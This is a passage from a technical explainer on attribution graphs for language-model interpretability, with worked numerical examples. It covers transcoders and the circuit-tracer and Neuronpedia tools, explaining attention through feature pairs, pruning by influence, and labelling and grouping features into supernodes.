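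An older method sets each active feature to zero in turn and reruns the model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, point out that this requires one forward pass per feature, which takes a lot of compute even for small models. Each rerun also measures the feature's total effect along all routes, so it doesn't identify the individual steps. Gradient-based estimates are faster but less accurate.

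The backward method also needs one pass per target, so it takes longer when more features are active. To save time, the software can start with the logits, then process features in order of their estimated influence on the output. Hanna and Ameisen stopped after 7,500 features. A graph took them seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version.

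### What fixing the nonlinear parts buys and costs

Fixing attention and normalisation makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from its sources. The edges are then exact for the local replacement model, and no averaging is needed. If attention and normalisation could vary, there would be no single correct way to divide a feature's input among its sources. The attention weights at a position must add up to one, so anything that draws attention towards one word takes it away from others. A feature that writes a large vector to the residual stream increases the normalisation denominator, which shrinks every other signal at that position.

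The biggest limitation is that the graph leaves out effects on attention, so a weak edge is poor evidence that a word was unimportant. In the acronym example, "National" seems to have almost no influence on the answer, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. Anthropic's researchers later called attention a major missing piece of the method.

Fixing normalisation may also distort the size of predicted effects. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the same activity in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but after several layers their sizes could differ greatly even where their directions were still similar. The researchers suspect that the constant denominators cause this, since normalisation in the original model can dampen a change.

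Another limit is that the sum of edges describes only the features that were active on the prompt, at the strength they had. Because features have thresholds, a large enough change could switch one of them off or activate a feature that isn't in the graph.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The prompt is "the capital of the country containing Lyon is", and the target token is "Paris". All thresholds are zero and there are no biases. The graph has three features ("France", "say a capital" and "say Paris"), two prompt tokens, one error node and one logit. A real graph would have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

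| From | To | Calculation | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" token | France | | 4.0 |
| Error | France | | 1.0 |
| "capital" token | Say a capital | | 3.0 |
| France | Say Paris | 5.0 × 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Say a capital | Say Paris | 3.0 × 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "Lyon" token | Say Paris | | −1.0 |
| Say Paris | Paris logit | 6.0 × 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "Lyon" token | Paris logit | | 1.0 |

Each node's activation is the sum of its incoming edges. France receives 4.0 + 1.0 = 5.0, and "say a capital" receives 3.0. "Say Paris" receives 4.0 + 3.0 − 1.0 = 6.0. The Paris logit is 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0.

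The path from "Lyon" to "say Paris" through France has two steps, one from the city to its country and one from the country to its capital. "Say a capital" joins the path at the second step. Without "say a capital", France would still add 4.0 to "say Paris", but the total at "say Paris" would fall from 6.0 to 3.0 and the Paris logit from 4.0 to 2.5.

The graph also has an edge from "Lyon" to the Paris logit that bypasses France and adds 1.0. Such an edge might form if Lyon and Paris often appeared together in the training text. The model in this example therefore relies partly on the two-step path and partly on a direct association.

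The edge from "Lyon" to the "say Paris" feature is negative. It lowers the feature from 7.0 to 6.0, which reduces the logit by 0.5. A single token can promote an answer along one path and suppress it along another.

Multiplying the weights along a path gives that path's contribution to the Paris logit. "Lyon" contributes 4.0 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 through France, −1.0 × 0.5 = −0.5 through the suppressing edge and 1.0 through the shortcut, for a total of 2.1. The "capital" token contributes 3.0 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 1.5. The error node contributes the remaining 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so this graph leaves a tenth of the 4.0 logit unexplained.

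### One logit or the difference between two

A model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a feature adds 2 to the logit of every token, no probability changes. Hanna and Ameisen therefore subtract the average of all tokens' output directions from the target token's. An edge to the Paris logit then measures how much a source raises that logit relative to the average logit across the vocabulary.

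That comparison still gives credit to sources that raise a whole group of likely answers. In the article task, features that prepare for any article promote both "a" and "an", so they do little to explain why the model chose "an" over "a". Hanna and Ameisen think much of the influence on the output passed through features of this kind, and found that only a small part passed through the features for the planned word.

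The alternative is to trace the difference between two logits. The edge from a source to the difference between tokens $A$ and $B$ is

$$E_{s \to A-B} = E_{s \to A} - E_{s \to B}$$

Anything that promotes both tokens equally cancels out. In the invented example, suppose the "Lyon" token also has a direct edge of 2.5 to the "Lyon" logit, since models often repeat names from the prompt. Its direct edge to the difference between the "Paris" and "Lyon" logits is then 1.0 − 2.5 = −1.5. Its direct effect favours "Paris" over the average token, but favours "Lyon" even more.

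The logit difference suits questions with two known candidates, such as the two names in the Mary and John task or a singular and a plural verb. But the researcher has to choose the rival answer in advance, and a different rival gives a different graph. Subtracting the logits can also hide necessary steps. If "say a capital" raised the Paris and Rome logits equally, its direct edge to their difference would be zero, even though the model might not name a city at all without that feature. A single logit is therefore the safer target for a first look at an unfamiliar prompt.

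### circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

Most researchers can use the open-source library circuit-tracer instead of writing this code themselves. It computes the graphs, prepares them for viewing and lets users test their findings by changing features. Anthropic credits it to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who developed it in the company's fellowship programme. The library works with any compatible transcoders and needs only a single prompt as input, whereas earlier tools needed a dataset of examples. By default it traces the most likely next tokens, but users can choose a particular token or the difference between two.

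PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, in the public index of Python software, covers version 0.5.0 and lists ready-made transcoders for five families of open models:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |
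| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, the kind for which Shabalin and Piotrowski consider transcoders impractical. The page gives no accuracy figures for the GPT-OSS transcoder, so the listing alone doesn't show that they're wrong. Gemma 3 works only with a second, experimental version of the library's underlying software, which is slower and uses more memory.

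Memory is the main hardware requirement. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. Their advice dates from November 2025, when the largest model they had tested had 14 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 needs about 54 gigabytes for its weights alone, at the usual two bytes per parameter. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps their decoder vectors on disk and loads them only when needed. This lets users trace Gemma 2 2B on the free processors of Google Colab, an online service for running code.

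Long prompts are harder to trace. The number of active features and the number of backward passes both grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. The table of edges has a row and a column for every node, so a prompt twice as long needs roughly four times the space. The library has no fixed limit on prompt length, but by default it traces at most 7,500 features. A prompt of 32 tokens would reach that number at 235 active features per token, the average for Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder. If a prompt has more active features than that, the library leaves out those with the least estimated influence, so the graph is incomplete even before it is simplified.

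Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, offers the same method without any programming. In its *Circuit Tracer*, users select a model and a set of transcoders, then open an existing graph or enter a new prompt. One panel shows the whole graph, or as much of it as users choose to display. Clicking a node lists its strongest incoming and outgoing edges. If the node is a feature, the site also shows the texts that activate it most, the tokens it most promotes and suppresses, and a label written by a language model. Users can pin important nodes to a separate panel, group and rename them, and share the result as a link.

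The site started with Gemma 2 2B and had added Qwen-3 4B by November 2025. People who study other models can compute graphs elsewhere and upload them, according to Neuronpedia. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs of Qwen-3 1.7B with an additional kind of node for attention. These graphs rely on work by OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, which trained sparse replacements for both the attention and MLP layers. Selecting an attention node shows the pairs of features that made the model attend from one position to another.

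## Explaining where the model attends

An attribution graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can't show why the model attended where it did. This gap is minor on many prompts, but on others the main step is choosing where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which the omission made their graphs essentially useless. The Qwen-3 graphs that Hanna and Ameisen published in April 2026 have the same gap.

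### Two graphs that miss the main step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. These edges show that the model wrote "Sally" because the word occurred earlier, but "visiting" and "sad" also occurred earlier, and the graph doesn't show why the model chose "Sally" instead. Earlier work on small models had already explained this choice. An attention head attends to "Sally" because the token before it, "Aunt", is also the current token. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards on this prompt.

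The other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter itself and to a feature active on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

The researchers manually found three features that are active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role, but the researchers still had to guess how they affect attention. One alternative was that the model attaches a shared marker to each letter and its answer, then uses the marker to attend directly to the correct letter.

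### How a head selects and copies

Each head converts the residual stream at a position into three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each of these vectors has 64. The QK circuit computes an attention score for two positions by taking the dot product of the query at one with the key at the other. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, called the attention pattern, which determine how much of each position's value the OV circuit carries to the query's position.

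An attention head computes keys and values with different matrices, so it can select a position because of one property and copy a different property from it. In the example, heads can select "Sally" because it follows "Aunt", and then copy the name. An ordinary attribution graph shows only the copying, not why the head selected that position.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover the selection too. Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the position that attends and $x_k$ the stream at a position it could attend to. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score is

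$$S = x_q^T\, W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$$

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each of the two vectors as a sum of features, a constant bias $b$ and an error:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j c_j d_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $a_i$ and $c_j$ are the activations of the features at the two positions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the directions in which they write. Substituting these sums into the score and multiplying out gives

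$$S = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, c_j \,(d_i^T\, W_{QK}\, d_j) \;+\; \text{terms that contain } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Each term in the double sum pairs a feature on the query side with one on the key side. It is positive if the pair raises the score and negative if it lowers it. The terms outside the double sum have a bias or an error on at least one side. All the terms add up exactly to the score, and Kamath and colleagues list them by size.

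In this example with invented numbers, two features are active at the second "Aunt" and two at "Sally". The activations are in brackets, and the third number in each product is $d_i^T W_{QK} d_j$.

| Query side | Key side: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) | Key side: "first name" (3) |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (2) | 2 × 2 × 0.9 = 3.6 | 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 |
| "A name comes next" (1) | 1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1 × 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |

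With no biases or errors, the score for "Sally" is 5.6, and 3.6 of it comes from a single pair. Now suppose the prompt also mentions Tom, and that only the "first name" feature is active there, again at 3. The score for "Tom" is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. If these were the only two positions, softmax would give "Sally" about 98% of the attention. Without the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, both scores would be 1.8 and each name would get half. The "first name" pairs therefore help explain why the head attends to names, but not why it attends more to "Sally" than to "Tom".

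### Connecting the pairs to the graph

A list of pairs is useful only if researchers know which heads matter. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a head loading for each head on each edge, which is the part of the edge that runs through that head. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t \,(d_t^T\, W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s)\, A^h_{ts}$$

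where $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight that the target's position gives to the source's. A researcher starts with an edge between two positions, finds the heads with the largest loadings, and then reads the list of feature pairs for those heads at those two positions.

This works only if the two features are in neighbouring layers. Across many layers, information can travel through chains of several heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses one layer. They had also tried adding features for the attention layers to transcoder graphs, but errors built up across layers and error nodes dominated the results.

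The switch brings back the problem that transcoders had solved, because edges through MLP layers are no longer linear.

### What the pairs revealed

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the method showed two rounds of attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, heads attend from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt". This attention comes mainly from "first name" features on the query side interacting with key-side features for a title before a name, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr." These heads record at the "Sally" position that the previous token was "Aunt". In the second round, heads at the later "Aunt" attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. They copy "Sally" to the later "Aunt" position, where it activates "say Sally" features.

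To test this, the researchers changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the key side, only inside the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings. When they removed these features, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. This is good evidence for the second round, because the features could affect those heads only through attention.

Several pairs of query and key features can act independently. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", the model outputs "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side pair with features for the token after "Mary" on the key side, while features for the names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. The cross terms between these two groups are weak. Features for names also pair with the bias on the query side, so these heads seem to attend more to names in general.

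In the multiple-choice question, the bias on the query side pairs with "correct answer" features on the key side. This inclines the heads to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens and injected them on A's or C's, the model's choice changed. The method explains how recognising 1945 as correct leads to the letter "B". It explains less about the recognition itself, which seems to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of World War II, because error nodes hid most of the inputs from other token positions.

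Kamath and colleagues also studied how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the colour is red. The features on "banana" that fed into the two answers were similar, with no obvious reason why they should lead to different results, but different attention heads carried them. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads" do so when they conflict. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

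When the team strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18+5=23, although the researchers call their account preliminary. An ordinary graph would have shown similar sources leading to opposite answers, but not the heads that distinguish them.

### Many pairs and many heads

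The number of terms in an attention score grows with the product of the numbers of active features at the two positions. With 100 features active at each position, one score has 10,000 feature pairs. A 20-token prompt has 210 combinations of a position with itself or an earlier one, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the prompt would produce about 300 million pairs. Head loadings let researchers skip most of these pairs, but they still have to read the lists that remain.

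Two papers look for more compact descriptions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the shared query-key space into a few low-dimensional parts. A score is high when the query and the key align within one of these parts. In language models, the researchers found parts for categories of meaning and for binding, which links items that belong together. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates from the weights alone what score any two features would produce in a given head. This requires no prompt, but it can't show which features are active together in a particular text.

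Another difficulty is that one job may be spread over many heads. To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change about 3% to 10% of its heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, heads in later layers start to. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many heads.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report more general, preliminary evidence in *Progress on Attention*. They trained features to imitate an attention layer in an 18-layer model and let each feature use a mixture of heads. Features limited to a single head were harder to interpret, and usually two to four times as many had to be active for the same accuracy. Studying one head at a time can therefore miss a mechanism or make it look weaker than it is.

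The pairs explain a single score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at every other position. Sally may receive more attention because something lowered Tom's score. The method also lists the negative pairs for Tom, but researchers have to look for them by hand. It doesn't fully account for word order either, because many models adjust queries and keys by position, which affects the score without appearing in any feature. In a text with several titled names, each name should attend to its own title, and Kamath and colleagues left the question of how it does so to later work.

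### Making attention sparse by further training

An alternative is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every connection between two positions in every head. The gate between positions $i$ and $j$ is either 0 or 1, and the model draws it at random with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

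$$G_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^T k_j)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the dot product to a number between 0 and 1. The gate multiplies the ordinary attention weight, so a closed gate blocks the connection completely, whereas softmax always leaves some weight on every position. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the model's prediction loss stays below a target:

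$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,|G_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad CE \le \tau$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $|G_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, $CE$ is the loss and $\tau$ is the target loss. The pressure towards sparsity increases while the loss is below the target and decreases when the loss is above it.

Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo kept 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, compared with 3.48 originally, and 2.29 for OLMo, compared with 2.25. The sparse OLMo also largely kept its performance on a range of benchmarks.

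In the modified GPT-2, nine heads accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer when it had to continue a repeated string of letters, compared with 61 heads in the original model.

The researchers also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. To account for 90% of the attribution on an edge, the sparse version needed on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (one position attending to another within one head) and 3.4 times fewer heads. Calculating these contributions took minutes per graph instead of hours. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", versus more than forty in the original.

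These graph results are for GPT-2 only, because training a cross-layer transcoder for OLMo-7B would have taken too much compute. A larger limitation is that the graph describes the retrained model. The condition on the loss keeps that model's predictions about as good as before, but it may compute them differently. Sparse post-training is therefore most useful to someone who can deploy the sparse model itself, since anyone studying the original would still need to test whether it uses the same circuit.

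### Replacing attention layers with interpretable units

Other researchers leave the model as it is and train a readable substitute for its attention layers, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP layer. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with a layer of many simple heads. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't resolve difficulties in training.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes a more successful version called Lorsa, in which each layer has many heads that are rarely active and each carry information along a single direction. Combining Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer transformer produced a clear graph of how the model continues a repeated sequence, but the model was too limited to show much else.

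The attention nodes in the Qwen3-1.7B graphs from Lin and colleagues are Lorsa heads. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the feature pairs behind each head's attention and the single features that contribute most. These graphs are the easiest for an outsider to use for studying attention because the units are already trained. But the release page gives no measure of how closely the Lorsa heads reproduce the original model's attention patterns, so a surprising explanation needs testing before anyone relies on it.

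### Recognising a graph that depends on attention

Four signs suggest that the important step is missing from an ordinary graph:

- The answer already appears in the prompt, and the strongest edges run from that word straight to its own logit or to a "say" feature for it.
- The prompt contains several possible answers, and nothing in the graph explains why the model took one and not the others.
- A word that ought to matter has almost no influence in the graph, yet replacing it changes the answer.
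- Two prompts lead to opposite answers, although similar features feed into both.

A researcher who sees one of these signs can run the original model twice with the same change to a suspect feature, first letting the attention patterns change and then freezing them all at their recorded values. If the answer changes only in the first run, the feature acts through attention, and no path in the ordinary graph will show its effect.

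The next step is to find which heads carry the edge and which features drive their scores. Labels for heads need particular care. Kamath and colleagues name a head after its role on the prompt they are studying, but don't expect it to have only that role elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating attention heads, modelled on displays that show how a feature behaves across a wide range of text. Looking at a head on many texts is useful before calling it, for example, a "correct answer" head.

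## Pruning, labelling and grouping the graph

An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so software first prunes it by deleting the least important nodes and edges.

### Measuring influence

A node can matter without having an edge to the target logit. In the invented Lyon example, "France" has no edge to the "Paris" logit, but removing it would lower that logit from 4.0 to 2.0. Pruning therefore needs a measure that includes indirect effects. Ameisen and colleagues use influence, which they calculate as follows:

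1. Replace every edge with its absolute value.
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they sum to 1.
3. Multiply these shares along each path from a node to the target logit, and add up the results for all paths.

Let $A_{ts}$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. The matrix $A^2$ then contains the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The sum over all paths is

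$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A graph with several output nodes needs one more step, an average weighted by the probability of each output token.

In the Lyon example, "say Paris" receives 4.0 from "France", 3.0 from "say a capital" and −1.0 from the "Lyon" token. The absolute values add up to 8.0, so the shares are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The "Paris" logit gets 0.75 of its input from "say Paris" and 0.25 directly from "Lyon". The influence of "France" is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. "Lyon" reaches the logit directly, through "say Paris" and through "France", so its influence is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.644.

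| Node | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Say Paris | 0.750 | 31% |
| "Lyon" token | 0.644 | 58% |
| France | 0.375 | 74% |
| Say a capital | 0.281 | 85% |
| "capital" token | 0.281 | 97% |
| Error | 0.075 | 100% |

A node's influence is also the probability that a random walk backwards through the graph from the logit passes through it, if each step chooses a source with probability equal to its share. One walk can pass through several nodes, so the influences add up to more than 1 (2.41 in this example). Influence measures importance but doesn't distinguish promoting from suppressing, because it is computed from absolute values.

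### What a threshold removes

The published pseudocode sorts the nodes by influence and keeps them until adding the next one would push their cumulative share of the total influence above a threshold (0.8 by default). In the Lyon example, the first three nodes reach 74%. Adding "say a capital" would bring the share to 85%, so the algorithm drops that node, along with the "capital" token and the error node.

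The pruned graph shows a path from "Lyon" through "France" and "say Paris" to the answer. It omits the branch through "say a capital", although the "Paris" logit would fall from 4.0 to 2.5 without that feature. Someone who sees only this graph might therefore wrongly conclude that the model ignores the word "capital". The threshold would have to be 0.97 to keep both nodes of the missing branch. At 0.9, the algorithm would keep only one of them, although their influence is equal.

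The algorithm then prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. It scores each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it leads to, then keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98% of the total. With the default settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand to balance readability against keeping important paths, and describe the choice as arbitrary. In circuit-tracer, users set both thresholds themselves.

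Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph, for another invented acronym, at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the graph's nodes is accounted for. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes more than three quarters of the nodes but reduces completeness by only a fifth. Most of the deleted nodes therefore contributed little individually, but a step that the model spreads over many weak features could disappear with them. A researcher should prune the graph again with a higher threshold before concluding that a step is absent.

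### Replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to prompt tokens through features alone. It equals the probability that the backward walk ends at a prompt token instead of an error node. For the unpruned Lyon graph it is 0.644 + 0.281 = 0.925, and the error node accounts for the other 0.075.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node with incoming edges, it takes the share of input that comes from features or prompt tokens, not from error nodes. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence:

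$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

Here $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$, and $e_t$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes. In the Lyon graph, only "France" receives input from an error node, and its share is 0.2. If the logit has a weight of 1, the completeness is 1 − (0.375 × 0.2) / 2.406, or about 0.97.

In a pruned graph, deleted nodes also count as errors. Pruning the Lyon graph at 0.8 therefore lowers its replacement score from 0.925 to 0.64 and its completeness from 0.97 to 0.83. The replacement score falls further because it excludes every path that contains an error.

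For the same reason, graphs with longer paths tend to have lower replacement scores. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs with default pruning for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The replacement score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The completeness scores were 0.80 and 0.78, respectively.

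The features in the two graphs explained individual steps about equally well, but the cross-layer graph explained far more of the route from prompt to answer. Path length could account for most of this difference. If a fifth of every node's input came from error nodes, a path would have a 0.64 chance of avoiding them over two steps and a 0.41 chance over four.

Reconstructing the model's activity more accurately doesn't always improve these scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders on 300 conversations. One had a slightly higher reconstruction error than another (0.167 versus 0.162) but did better on both scores. High scores also don't show that the original model takes the same steps, or that anyone has understood the features correctly.

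### Labelling the features

Researchers label a feature mainly by looking at passages where it is active, the tokens it promotes or suppresses most strongly, and its neighbours in the graph. The passages should include some where the feature is only weakly active, because the strongest examples may share a property that the weaker ones lack.

Features in early layers are often easy to label because they respond to a particular word or a few related words. Late layers contain many "say X" features, which are also easy to label because they promote particular tokens. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and their neighbours in the graph often help to identify them. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

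Lists of the tokens a feature promotes can be misleading for features in early layers. Researchers usually obtain these lists by comparing the direction in which a feature writes with each token's output direction, which ignores what later layers do. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that in early layers the listed tokens often resemble the words that activated the feature, so they are a poor guide to its effect. Its method is instead to strengthen the feature in passages where it is already active and record which next tokens become more or less likely.

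Passages have a similar weakness, because they show where a unit is active but not which earlier words activated it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined this for 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the activity came from text further back, which a reader would miss by looking only at the words around the highlighted token.

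Researchers can test labels unusually strictly in arithmetic, because they can measure a feature on every problem of a given kind. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, they mislabelled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. The mistake was natural, since the passages they read often continued with a number ending in 5. They could correct it by recording the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, because a feature for any sum ending in 5 would also be active for numbers ending in 7 and 8.

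The first label identifies a pair of final digits and the second identifies a property of the answer, so the wrong label makes the model appear to reach the answer one step too early. The researchers expect such errors to be much worse for features related to refusing a request, where many meanings are similar and nobody can list every case.

### Grouping features into supernodes

Even a pruned graph often contains hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. In the acronym example, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in a different context or capitalization. Only the word's first letter, D, matters on this prompt, and all three features promote the same later features, so a researcher can combine them into a supernode.

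Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. If one feature promotes a token and another suppresses it, their effects can cancel out, and the supernode may look unimportant even though both matter.

The right grouping depends on the prompt. In a question about electronics, the meaning of "digital" would matter more than its first letter, and the same three features might belong with features for computers. Some supernodes include features that would look out of place in other contexts. For example, the Michael Jordan supernode contains a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name.

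This helps explain why no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried in 2025 produced all the groups they needed. They clustered features by the directions in which the features write and by their connections in the graph. But features that write in similar directions can still differ in the one property that matters on a prompt, and features with little else in common can share it.

The simplified diagrams in published case studies depend on researchers' decisions about which features to include, which differences to ignore and what to call each group. Researchers often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one that indicates a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, and left readers to judge whether the groups made sense.

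A supernode labelled "Texas" is good evidence that features related to Texas are active, but how they are grouped depends partly on the analyst's judgment. Two careful analysts could therefore draw different diagrams from the same graph.

### Grouping by probe prompts

An experienced person may need about two hours to annotate one graph, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) uses additional prompts to find out what each feature does. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model picks out the important concepts and writes four or five similar sentences, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The software measures every feature on these sentences and uses fixed rules to assign it a role. The role may be to recognise one word, recognise a family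 of related words, respond broadly to a relationship, or promote a particular word.

The extra sentences help the software label one feature in Gemma 2 2B as "say capital". In those sentences, the feature is active on "is", "the" and "as", always shortly before "capital". On the original prompt alone, it would look like a detector for "is", the word on which it is most active there.

For the Dallas prompt, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-made version on Neuronpedia, with only 21 features, scored 0.70 and 0.30. Both scores depend on which features are kept, not on how they are grouped, so the method's higher scores mainly reflect its larger number of features.

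A swap test provides more evidence about the labels. Birardi and Paulo weakened the groups for one state and strengthened the corresponding Texas groups, then checked whether the model named Austin instead of the original state's capital. This worked for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human-made Texas groups. The human groups covered only the Dallas graph, so both versions used automatic groups for the state being weakened. Random features never produced the swap, and features chosen only for their high influence produced it in at most 6 of 49 cases, so choosing features by role worked much better than choosing them by influence alone.

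The method was less dependable on other subjects. Random groups of features almost always failed, but so did many of the labelled ones:

| Question | Swaps tried | Success, labelled groups | Success, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's maker | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

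These figures count the best result for each pair after the software had tried several combinations of groups and different intervention strengths. They show that a suitable intervention often exists, but not that the first one a researcher tries will succeed. All four tasks also require the model to recall two linked facts, so the results don't show whether the rules work for other kinds of prompts.

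### Grouping by causes and effects

ADAG, a method from Arora and colleagues, groups neurons without hand-written rules for their roles. For each neuron on each prompt, it records how much every prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It groups neurons only if both sets of contributions are similar. The researchers tested ADAG on questions about state capitals, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

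Requiring both kinds of similarity largely prevented pairs with opposite effects from ending up in the same group. When three standard clustering methods were used to make 16 or 64 groups, between 10% and 23% of the pairs inside a group had opposite effects on every measured output, compared with at most 0.1% for ADAG.

A language model then described each group's causes and effects, and another model used the descriptions to predict the measured values. For the causes, the predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.77 on average, about the same as with human descriptions (0.78). For the effects, the correlation was 0.81 with the generated descriptions and 0.65 with the human ones. The software produced several candidate descriptions and kept the one with the highest score, which gave the generated descriptions an advantage on this test.

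The averages also include some weak labels. The generated description of what activated the "say Austin" group scored 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the human description. With ADAG, a person still has to choose how many groups to divide the graph into.

### Giving the whole task to a language model

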